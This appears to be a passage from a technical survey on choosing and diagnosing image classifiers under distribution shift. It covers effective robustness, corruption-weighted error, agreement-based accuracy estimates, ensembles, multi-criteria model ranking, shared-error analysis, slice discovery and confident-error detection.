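Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used the line to separate robustness from accuracy. They fitted it to 78 ordinary ImageNet models, using a logit scale, which is very similar to the probit. If $\beta(x)$ now stands for the shifted accuracy that the line gives for clean accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

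$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{shift}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{clean}(f))$$

On the ImageNetV2 line above, a network with 76% clean accuracy should score 64%. One that scored 67% would have an effective robustness of 3 points. Relative mCE also adjusts for clean accuracy, but it compares each model's drop in accuracy with AlexNet's instead of with the usual drop for models with the same clean accuracy.

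Effective robustness should not decide the choice by itself. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under shift with one that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, but anyone who has to label the shifted images should use the second. They therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from applying a training method to a given network. On pairs of nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of -8.5 points. On average, their shifted accuracy was higher than expected from their standard accuracy, but lower than that of the same networks with ordinary training.

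Among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested, changing the architecture hardly moved a model off the line that predicts accuracy under shift from standard ImageNet accuracy. Training on more varied data was the main exception, but it helped little on shifts like ImageNetV2. There, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points and Noisy Student gained 1.1, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images fell 0.2 points below the line. The gains were much larger on the renditions in ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points.

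Robustness to corruptions poorly predicted robustness to these natural shifts. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore a reason to choose a model for a place with noise, blur or fog, but only weak evidence that it will perform well on new photographs in general.

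### Where the line fails

The clearest failure in Miller and colleagues' study came when models had to detect tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they trained on scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

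Gaussian noise also broke the relation on CIFAR-10, where the line explained only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues replaced it with noise that had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the figure rose to 93%. This fits the frequency account of corruption errors, because clean accuracy does not measure how much a model depends on the fine detail that ordinary Gaussian noise obscures. Malik and colleagues' networks likewise differed greatly on contrast despite similar clean accuracy.

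The line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift can differ between groups of models. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife pictures. The line for ImageNet-A bends because the dataset includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point of clean accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

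The slope can even be negative, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the class, can be enough to cause this. This could happen if a network uses the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels and those features then change. Wrong labels alone evidently aren't enough, since ImageNet has many and accuracy on ImageNetV2 still rises in a nearly straight line with accuracy on ImageNet.

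*Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme recent exception. It compares ordinary networks with versions trained by three recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which combine augmentation with newer objectives and optimizers. Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%, but accuracy on ImageNet-C, as a share of clean accuracy, fell from 0.50 to between 0.04 and 0.06. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the recipes make networks fit the training distribution too closely. But a share of 0.06 means about 5% accuracy, well below the roughly 21% that AlexNet scored in 2019. An error in preparing the corrupted images for these networks could also explain such a low score, so the result needs an independent check.

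### Weighting errors by the deployment mix

When the deployment contains corruptions on which the candidates differ, the error pattern should affect the choice, and the way to use it is to weight each error rate by how often the corruption occurs. If a share $w_c$ of the images has corruption $c$, and a model gets a share $e_c$ of those images wrong, its expected error is

$$E = \sum_c w_c\, e_c$$

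Here are two invented models with almost the same plain average.

| | Noise | Blur | Fog | Plain average | 10% noise, 60% blur, 30% fog | 60% noise, 10% blur, 30% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 30% | 36.7% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 32% | 37.3% | 42.6% | 32.6% |

The two models have about the same benchmark average, but they suit different deployments. Model A makes a quarter fewer errors for a camera on a moving vehicle that takes mostly blurred pictures, while the other model makes fewer errors for a camera that works mostly in the dark.

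Operators usually don't know the exact mix of corruptions. B's expected error minus A's, in points, is $20w_{blur} + 2w_{fog} - 20w_{noise}$. With fog fixed at 30%, A is better as long as noise affects less than 36.5% of the images. An operator who believes that the share of noisy images is between 5% and 25% can therefore choose A without a more precise estimate.

A small sample of pictures from the site is often enough to choose between the models, and the pictures need labels only for the type of corruption, not for the objects in them. If 20 pictures divide into 2 noisy, 12 blurred and 6 foggy ones, A's estimated lead is 10.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 16. A more even mix requires a larger sample. With 30% noise, 40% blur and 30% fog, the lead is only 2.6 points, and it would take about 160 pictures to distinguish it from zero, though the choice matters less when the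 lead is this small.

The operator may instead be unsure which of two quite different mixes will occur. If the second mix in the table has probability $q$ and the first has probability $1-q$, A's expected error in percent is $32 + 10q$ and B's is $42.6 - 10q$, so A is better if $q$ is below 53%. A also has a slightly lower worst-case error, 42.0% compared with 42.6% for B. If the operator can use a clock or light sensor to tell which mix applies, running A on the first and B on the second keeps the error below 33% in both.

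The calculation requires error rates at the severities found on site, because two models' accuracy curves can cross as a corruption gets stronger. It also requires actual error rates rather than corruption errors, which are relative to ResNet-50. For example, ConvNeXt-T and MambaVision-S rank in opposite orders on noise and fog, so the choice between them could depend on the mix of corruptions on site. Their scores are corruption errors, so the operator must first multiply each one by ResNet-50's error rate on that corruption.

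### Agreement between models as a substitute for labels

Operators often have pictures from the site but no correct labels for them. Baek and colleagues estimated accuracy from such pictures by measuring how often pairs of networks gave the same label. They found that agreement between networks was linearly related across the original and shifted data only when accuracy was too, and that the two lines then had nearly the same slope and intercept.

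The simpler version of the method measures how often each pair of models agrees on clean images and on the new images, then fits a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale. Applying that line to a model's clean accuracy gives an estimate of its accuracy on the new images. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of -0.274, so a network with 76% clean accuracy gets an estimated 66%. The line fitted to measured accuracies gives 64%.

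A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new images. The table compares its average error with that of ATC, a method based on each model's confidence.

| Shift | Variation explained by the agreement line | Error of ALine-D, points | Error of ATC, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 99.3% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 99.6% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 97.4% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
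| Satellite images | 99.5% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tumour tissue | 22.6% | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 42.4% | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Baek and colleagues say that ALine-D beats earlier methods even where the linear trend does not hold. It did on the tissue images, but on the wildlife photographs a model's average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.5 points.

The estimates are of limited use for choosing between models. Where the agreement line fits well, they mostly rank models in the same order as clean accuracy, and an error of one or two points is as large as the gap between many candidates. The fit of the line is more useful, because a poor fit indicates that clean accuracy is not a safe guide. In that case the operator needs real labels. To find the better of two models, the operator only has to label the pictures on which they disagree, since on the rest both are right or both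 are wrong.

Earlier theory had linked agreement to accuracy only for models that are well calibrated within each class. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested whether ranking models by agreement also requires such calibration in practice. On ImageNet-R, this ranking had a correlation of 0.926 with the true ranking. On RxRx1, another shifted dataset, calibration was much worse, but the correlation was 0.979.

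### Geometric markers

Another approach uses no deployment images. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs in how a network represents images from its training distribution. An image's features, the numbers just before the last layer, mark a point in space, and the images of one class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues measured the cloud's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions of variation that matter for telling classes apart, and its utility, which falls towards 0 as the cloud collapses to a single point.

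Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different settings, producing networks with between 88% and 95% clean accuracy. They then froze each network and trained a new last layer on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Networks with low dimension and utility did worse on the new classes, even when their clean accuracy was the same, probably because they had kept only the details needed for the original ten classes.

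The practical test used 20 architectures from a public library, each available with older and newer weights. The newer weights always have higher accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-152, for example, has an accuracy of 82.3% with the newer weights and 78.3% with the older ones. With a retrained last layer, however, the older weights did better on flowers (84.7% against 81.2%) and on aircraft (35.5% against 23.2%). Chou and colleagues compared the two sets of weights on nine such datasets. Where dimension and utility both favored the same set, that set was better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Picking the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37% of all comparisons.

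The markers' success depends on the architecture. The study's text gives 15 architectures with a clear verdict, but its results list 14, which matches the 126 comparisons on nine datasets. The markers were right in 80 of 99 comparisons for the eleven CNNs, but in only 12 of 27 for the three ViTs, slightly worse than guessing. Eight of the CNNs belong to one family, RegNet, and probably share much of their training, so the 99 comparisons provide less evidence than 99 independent ones would.

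These geometric markers apply to moving a network to new classes. When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted pictures of the original classes, clean accuracy was the best predictor. An operator whose classes stay the same while the pictures get noisier should therefore not choose a model by its geometry. The advantage of the older weights also faded when Chou and colleagues retrained the whole network instead of only the last layer.

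### Combining models

An operator who can afford to run several models can benefit from differences in their errors directly. Suppose that three models each get 70% of images right, and the system returns the label that at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The vote is right on 78.4% of images, 8.4 points more than any single model. If the same number of errors were distributed differently across the images, the vote's accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

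| How the errors fall | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All miss the same images | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Independent | 34.3% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| No image missed by more than one | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Every missed image missed by exactly two | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 55% |

Real models mostly fall between the first two rows. Suppose that all three models are right or wrong together on a fraction $k$ of the images and independent on the rest. The error consistency of each pair is then $k$, and the vote is right on $0.7k + 0.784(1-k)$ of the images. At an error consistency of 0.7, which Geirhos and colleagues found that two ordinary CNNs can reach, the vote is right on 72.5%. Voting then adds 2.5 points for three times the computation, and one larger network might do better with the same computation.

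*Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) describes a 1990 proof by Hansen and Salamon that the error of a vote among models approaches zero as more models are added, provided that each is wrong on an image less than half the time and their errors are independent. In practice the errors are rarely independent, and severe corruption can push a model's error rate above half. If three independent models are each right on only 40% of the images, at least two are right on just 35%. With many classes, the wrong models may disagree with each other, so a single correct vote with high confidence can still win if the system takes confidence into account.

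A good way to find models with different errors is to look for models trained differently. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes et al., 2021) measured the share of images that exactly one model of a pair classifies correctly. This share grew as the two models' training methods became more different, from changing only the random starting values to changing the training dataset. The paper's ensembles relied on the models' confidence, so when only one model was right, the ensemble could be right but was not guaranteed to be.

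This suggests pairing a network trained on ImageNet labels with one trained differently, for instance on images and text, before trying a second architecture with the same training. The partner must also be accurate enough. If two independent models are each right on 80% of the images, adding a third to the vote helps only if the third is right on more than half.

### Nine criteria at once

Errors under shift are rarely the only concern. Hesse and colleagues scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities: clean accuracy, robustness to adversarial attacks, robustness to ImageNet-C's corruptions, robustness to other domains such as sketches, calibration error, balance between classes, focus on the object when the background changes, shape bias and number of parameters. They divided the three robustness scores by clean accuracy.

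For each design choice, they compared averages over matched groups of models. The table shows four of the nine qualities.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Corruptions | Other domains | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to transformer | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.0048 → 0.0046 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-21k, CNNs | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 |
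| ImageNet to ImageNet-21k, transformers | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| Learning without labels first, then full fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| Images with text | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

Pretraining without labels before fine-tuning improved most qualities, including class balance and focus on the object. When only the last layer was trained on labels, the same kind of pretraining lowered clean accuracy to 0.75 and object focus from 0.93 to 0.88. Adversarial training raised shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72 and resistance to attacks from 0.12 to 0.52, but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Models trained on images with text had by far the best robustness to other domains and the best class balance,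 but the worst calibration. An operator who wants to send uncertain images to a person should therefore be careful with these models' confidence scores.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that transformers beat CNNs on almost every quality they measured. They matched the two groups by number of parameters and left out CNNs from before 2020, but they advise caution because they could not control training as tightly as in their other comparisons. Only the differences in robustness to corruption, performance on other domains and object focus were statistically significant at the usual level, and the object focus scores were close, at 0.93 and 0.92.

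Some of the gains from more data are also what the trend line between clean and shifted accuracy predicts from higher clean accuracy. Dividing shifted accuracy by clean accuracy does not remove this effect, because the ratio can still rise with clean accuracy. On the ImageNetV2 line, a model with 76% clean accuracy keeps 84% of it under the shift, and a model with 85% keeps 88%, although neither has any effective robustness, meaning shifted accuracy above what the line predicts. The comparison of CNNs with transformers avoids this problem because their average clean accuracies were equal.

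To rank the models, Hesse and colleagues expressed each score $s_i$ as its distance from the average model $\mu_i$ in standard deviations $\sigma_i$, reversed the sign where lower is better, and took a weighted mean, which they call the QUBA score:

$$\mathrm{QUBA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The table lists the five best models and two older favourites.

| Model | Type | QUBA | Clean accuracy | Corruptions | Calibration error | Class balance |
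|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | Transformer | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.0039 | 0.83 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | Transformer | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.0130 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | CNN | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.0023 | 0.81 |
| Hiera-B | Transformer | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.0130 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | CNN | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.0048 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.0034 | 0.79 |
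| ResNet-50 | CNN | -0.31 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.0021 | 0.75 |

Two of the top five are CNNs, and all five learned at least partly from unlabelled images. ViT-B/16 ranked 124th and ResNet-50 ranked 214th, though much of the research on error patterns uses these two models.

The ranking depends on the weights. By default, each of the three kinds of robustness has a weight of 1/3, object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each, and the other four qualities have 1 each. Robustness to corruption therefore makes up only 1/18 of the score, and a model gains three times as much from being one standard deviation smaller as from being one standard deviation more robust to corruption. Hesse and colleagues intend users to change the weights. For an outdoor camera, it would also make sense to replace the average over ImageNet-C with the expected error for the local mix of corruptions. Because a weighted mean still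 lets a strength in one quality make up for a failure in another, models that fail a firm requirement, such as a maximum calibration error, should be removed before the rest are ranked. A limit of 0.01 would remove both Hiera models, which rank second and fourth.

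## Finding the cause of a model's failures

The model an operator chooses will still make mistakes, and the right fix depends on their cause. Wrong labels need to be corrected, missing kinds of training images need to be collected, and a weakness specific to one network may be a reason to replace it. Checking whether other networks make the same mistakes is an easy way to get a first clue to the cause.

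### The same errors in ten architectures

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors of ten classifiers on Salinas, a hyperspectral image of farmland. Hyperspectral images record many narrow wavelength bands at each pixel instead of only red, green and blue, and Salinas has 204 usable bands. The classifiers assign each pixel to one of 16 kinds of land cover. They include a random forest (a vote among decision trees), several CNNs, a transformer and a state-space model.

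Researchers usually split the pixels of a hyperspectral image at random into training and test sets. On the Salinas image, this put 47.7% of the test pixels right next to a training pixel, often in the same field, so the test was too easy. Faghih and colleagues instead assigned whole blocks of land to either training or testing and left a buffer between them.

A buffer alone is not enough, because half of the classifiers take in a square patch around each pixel. A patch of radius $r$ extends $r$ pixels in every direction, so two patches share pixels if their centres are at most $2r$ apart. Keeping them separate requires a distance of

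$$d \geq 2r + 1$$

For patches of 5 by 5 pixels, $r$ is 2 and the centres must be at least 5 pixels apart. Faghih and colleagues allowed no larger patches and dropped every pixel whose patch touched the buffer or another part of the split, which left 39,191 test pixels. Training and test patches can still share unlabelled pixels, but they accept this because those pixels carry no class information.

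The ten classifiers were scored by Macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores of the classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The F1 of a class is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ counts the pixels correctly assigned to the class, $FP$ those wrongly assigned to it, and $FN$ those that belong to it but weren't assigned to it. With training sets of equal size, the classifiers averaged 0.926 on the random split and 0.779 on the separated one. On the separated split, a ConvNeXt was best at 0.848 and a linear method worst at 0.675.

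Despite this difference, their errors overlapped heavily. The mean overlap between two classifiers' misclassified pixels was 0.471, probably calculated as the number of pixels both missed divided by the number at least one missed. If two classifiers each missed 20% of the pixels independently, the overlap would be 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11. If each missed 20% and the overlap was 0.471, their error consistency would be 0.55.

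In one set of training runs, all ten classifiers misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. If their errors were independent, all ten would misclassify fewer than one pixel in common on average, even if each misclassified 30% of the pixels. Nearly all of the 1,779 pixels belong to class 8 or class 15. Of the errors on these pixels, 83% are class 8 pixels labeled as class 15, and only 2% are the reverse.

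Faghih and colleagues conclude that the spectra are ambiguous and that no architecture they tested resolves the ambiguity. They rule out confusion at the edges of fields, because pixels of the two classes are always at least three pixels apart, too far for a 5-by-5 patch centred on one to include the other. The class definitions may be part of the problem, since the University of the Basque Country's description of the image, *Hyperspectral Remote Sensing Scenes*, lists class 8 as untrained grapes and class 15 as untrained vineyard.

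The data are a likely cause, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether the spectra are ambiguous or the training set is unrepresentative. If the spectra of the two classes simply overlapped, we would expect errors in both directions. Errors in one direction could also arise if part of the class 8 land looked different from the part used for training, or had the wrong label. All ten classifiers missed the same 1,156 pixels in all five sets of runs, but every run used the same split. Training on a different part of the fields would be a better way to separate these explanations.

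### What shared errors can reveal

There is a simple argument for blaming the data when many models miss the same image. Suppose that a share $q$ of the test images have wrong labels, that a classifier's answer counts as an error on such an image with probability $a$, and that it misses a correctly labelled image with probability $e$. If the classifiers' errors are independent within each group, the odds that an image missed by all $n$ classifiers has a wrong label are

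$$\frac{q}{1-q}\left(\frac{a}{e}\right)^n$$

With $q$ = 2%, $a$ = 90% and $e$ = 20%, the probability that the label is wrong is 8% after one classifier misses the image, 65% after three miss it and over 99.99% after ten miss it. If only one of the ten misses it, the label is almost certainly correct and the problem lies with that classifier. As a rule of thumb, an error that the classifiers share suggests a problem with the data, while an error that only one makes suggests a problem with that model.

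The rule misleads when models share a weakness. For example, networks trained on the same pictures may all depend on texture and so misclassify a shorn sheep. If each network misclassifies 80% of shorn sheep, ten networks missing the same picture raises the probability that its label is wrong only from 2% to 6%. Guo found no wrong label on over a third of the images that every classifier missed, so many of those were probably real failures. Collecting more training data might fix these failures, but relabelling the test set would not.

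Errors that only some networks make can also come from the data. If a picture shows a desk and a lamp but its only label is "desk", some networks will predict "desk" and others "lamp", and the benchmark will count only the "lamp" predictions as errors.

Comparing models' errors reveals more about the cause when the models had different training data. If several models misclassify the same pictures but a person, or a model trained on other pictures, classifies them correctly, the pictures contain enough information and their labels are probably correct. The types of error are less useful for identifying a fault in the architecture. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, found across more than 900 models that accuracy strongly predicted the portion of each error type, whatever the architecture, size or pretraining data.

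### Finding a failing subgroup without annotations

Comparing models does not show what one model's errors have in common. One way to find this is to look for error slices, which are groups of similar pictures on which the model does consistently badly. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) calls an attribute an error attribute if the model's error rate is much higher on pictures of a class that have it than on pictures of the same class that don't. This is easy to check when the attribute has been annotated, as in ImageNet-X.

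Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, looked for such groups without annotations. They run the model on labelled pictures that were not in its training set and mark each answer as right or wrong. They then use CLIP to turn each picture into an embedding, a vector that lies close to those of similar pictures. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that looks for a flat boundary between the right answers and the wrong ones. It gives a picture with embedding $x$ the score

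$$h(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

A negative score predicts that the model will misclassify the image. The vector $w$ is a direction in the embedding space along which images tend to become easier for the model to classify.

To find $w$ and $b$, the SVM minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - c_i\,h(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one. The first term favours a wide gap between the two groups, the second penalizes pictures on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $C$ sets the balance. A flat boundary can predict errors on new pictures only if many of the errors have something in common. Jain and colleagues therefore use the SVM's accuracy on pictures held out from its own training to measure how consistent the failure is.

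Jain and colleagues use CLIP's embeddings because the model's own features can hide the problem. A network that has memorized its few training pictures of older women may represent them quite differently from new ones. CLIP also embeds text, so they can describe the failure in words. They subtract the embedding of a general caption, such as "a photo of a cat", from the embedding of a more specific one, and score the difference with the SVM. For a network trained on part of CIFAR-10, this method identified white cats on grass as hard to classify.

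One test of the method used photographs of faces that the network had to label as young or old. The training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Young men and old women made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the pictures that the SVMs flagged, so a picture from one of these two groups was about 16 times as likely to be flagged as any other.

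Jain and colleagues then retrained the network with double weight on the flagged training pictures. For comparison, they used the annotations to give double weight to every picture of a young man or an old woman.

| Training | Young men | Old women | Young women | Old men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.8% | 54.2% | 91.5% | 90.4% | 79.5% |
| Double weight on flagged pictures | 59.0% | 56.8% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 79.6% |
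| Double weight using annotations | 60.0% | 56.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 79.7% |

The SVMs worked nearly as well as the annotations, but neither came close to fixing the problem. After training with double weight on the flagged pictures, the model still scored 33 points lower on old women than on old men.

The method also found a subgroup that nobody had planted. Among chest X-rays without effusion (fluid around the lungs), those taken from front to back, a position often used for patients too ill to stand, made up 38% of the total but 60% of those flagged. Based on Jain and colleagues' figures, the network was wrong on about 18% of the front-to-back X-rays and 9% of the others. The flags are a poor guide to individual errors, though. The SVM flagged 28% of the X-rays and the network got only 13% wrong, so more than half of the flagged X-rays must have been classified correctly.

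### Noise that is detected but not repaired

Jain and colleagues also tried the method on Gaussian noise, made with ImageNet-C's code. They added noise to 10% of the training pictures and half of the test pictures. A ResNet-18 got 43.0% of the noisy test pictures right, which implies that it got about 55% of the clean ones right. The SVMs picked out the noisy pictures more reliably than the network's low confidence did. They could do so because noise was more common among the errors and was detectable in CLIP's embeddings.

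The researchers expected no improvement from giving flagged pictures more weight or adding more of them, and did not test either approach. They reasoned that the model fails on noisy pictures because they are hard, not because they are underrepresented or because the model relies on a misleading cue. If noise has erased the details that separate two dog breeds, giving the noisy pictures more weight will not restore those details.

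Noisy pictures were underrepresented in this experiment, making up 10% of the training set but 50% of the test set. Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 had also performed much better under Gaussian noise after training on noisy images. More noisy pictures might well have helped here, so the experiment that Jain and colleagues left out would have been worth running.

The noise test also showed that having only one direction per class is a limitation, because a single direction can mix several causes of failure. For tench, a kind of fish, the lowest-scoring pictures were not always noisy, and some seemed hard because the fish was in a strange position.

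Later methods address other weaknesses. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, object that groups found in an embedding space are often hard to interpret, and that the usual benchmarks contain only simple misleading correlations. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, note that an explanation produced outside the model may not match how the model reached its answer. Their method requires a model that first predicts concepts people can understand and then bases the label on them, so a wrong concept can be linked directly to a wrong label. *DEXTER* (2025) instead searches for words that strongly activate a class in an ordinary model. It doesn't use the model's training data, but it still relies on CLIP to match the words to pictures.

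### Confident errors in use

All of these methods need a set of known errors, but a model in use produces answers that nobody checks. Operators often accept an answer automatically if the model's confidence (the highest probability it gives to any class) is above a threshold, so confident errors pass unnoticed. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tried to catch more of these errors with CANARY, a detector that uses a second signal alongside confidence and doesn't require retraining the classifier.

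The second signal measures how unusual a picture's features are for the predicted class. Confidence is a single number, so most small changes in the hundreds of features barely affect it. Shin and Kim remove the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training pictures vary most, because confidence already reflects most of their information about errors. In the remaining directions, they measure the distance $d$ from the new picture to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class.

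They then put both signals on a common scale. Let $s_m$ be the share of correctly classified validation pictures with lower confidence than the new picture, and $s_r$ the share with a larger distance. The combined score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w)\ln s_r$$

and a low score warns of an error. Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ on clean pictures only. With $w$ = 0.8, a picture with $s_m$ = 0.6 and $s_r$ = 0.01 scores -1.33, and one with $s_m$ = 0.4 and $s_r$ = 0.5 scores -0.87. The network is more confident about the first picture, but the first picture looks so unlike others of its predicted class that CANARY trusts it less.

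A good score ranks right answers above wrong ones. One measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shin and Kim's main measure, e-AURC, is based on the error rate among accepted pictures as the operator accepts more of them, starting with the highest score. Suppose four pictures, in order of score, are right, wrong, right and right. The error rates after accepting one, two, three and four pictures are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.27. If the wrong answer were last, the average would be 0.06. The e-AURC is the difference, 0.21, so a perfect ranking has an e-AURC of 0 however accurate the classifier is.

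The table shows, in hundredths, how much CANARY improved AUROC over confidence alone. The average covers 77 conditions, 75 from ImageNet-C plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. ObjectNet is a separate collection of photographs taken under controlled conditions.

| Network | AUROC of confidence, clean images | Average gain | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
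| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.88 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

CANARY tends to help more when a network's confidence is worse at ranking its answers on clean images. Architecture does not explain the size of the gains well, because the two transformers, ViT and Swin, have very different gains. Shin and Kim also tested a second ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning and a clean AUROC of 0.865, and its average gain was 0.42. They conclude that the quality of the confidence score drives the gain. Architecture cannot explain the difference between the two ViTs, but fine-tuning also changes a network's features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence.

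CANARY's gains over confidence are reliable but small. Its e-AURC was equal or better in 382 of 385 combinations of network and condition, and negligibly worse in the other three. Even for EfficientNet-B4, the average gain puts only about 9 more of every 1,000 pairs of right and wrong answers in the correct order. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.556, which is still close to guessing.

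CANARY is also not the best choice for every shift. On ImageNet-R, all five networks got better results with fDBD, an older detector that uses a picture's distance from the boundaries between classes. With ViT-B/16, fDBD's AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.829 for CANARY. CANARY has the best average because it does better on most of the corruptions, which make up nearly all of the 77 conditions.

By design, CANARY misses errors on pictures that look typical of the wrong class, so an operator who sends only low-scoring pictures to a person will never learn about them. Having the person also check a random sample of the accepted pictures would reveal some of these errors and provide a less selective set of errors in which to look for subgroups.

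### From a drop in accuracy to a tested fix

Suppose a classifier labels birds at a feeder, and its accuracy seems to fall from 90% to 82% after the operator installs a new camera. The operator should first confirm the drop. With 500 labelled pictures from each camera, the 95% interval for the drop is about 4 to 12 points, but with 50 from each it would include zero. The 90% figure may also be too high, as on Salinas, if its test pictures were taken seconds after training pictures. The software may crop or resize the new camera's pictures differently, which is quick to check.

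The next step is to find where the errors are. Suppose that 60 of the 90 errors on the new camera's pictures are among the 150 pictures taken at dusk. The error rate is then 40% at dusk and 9% at other times, so the new camera's problem is mostly at dusk. If the operator tried many ways of dividing the pictures before finding this one, they need to confirm it on new pictures, because some divisions will look important by chance. Errors that a differently trained model also makes are good candidates for a label check.

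A classifier may fail on pictures taken at dusk because they are darker, because they are noisier, or because they show different species. To test darkness and noise separately, the operator can take daylight pictures, darken one copy of each, and add noise to another at the strength measured at dusk. If the error rate rises from 9% to 11% on the dark copies and to 36% on the noisy ones, noise is the main problem. To test a cue such as a watermark, the operator should paint over it in one copy and over an equally large patch elsewhere in another, since any edit can change a network's predictions.

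The fix should match the cause of the failure. Training on noisy pictures or using a better lamp may reduce errors caused by noise, and adding photographs of a rare species may help the network recognize it. If the network relies on a misleading cue, the training set needs pictures in which that cue doesn't predict the label.

A fix can also cause new errors. For example, the noise training that helped Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 made it less accurate on foggy images. When Jain and colleagues added generated pictures of hard cases to CIFAR-10, accuracy improved on similar real pictures, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. Removing one misleading cue can make a network rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect and notes that any collection of edited pictures covers only some of the cues in real data.

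The operator should therefore measure the error rate again for every corruption that matters at the site, not only noise, including fog if the feeder is outdoors. Even this can miss a new problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such repairs, warns that the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids the cues its developers already know about. Testing the model on pictures from the feeder that were not used to find or fix the fault may reveal new cues.
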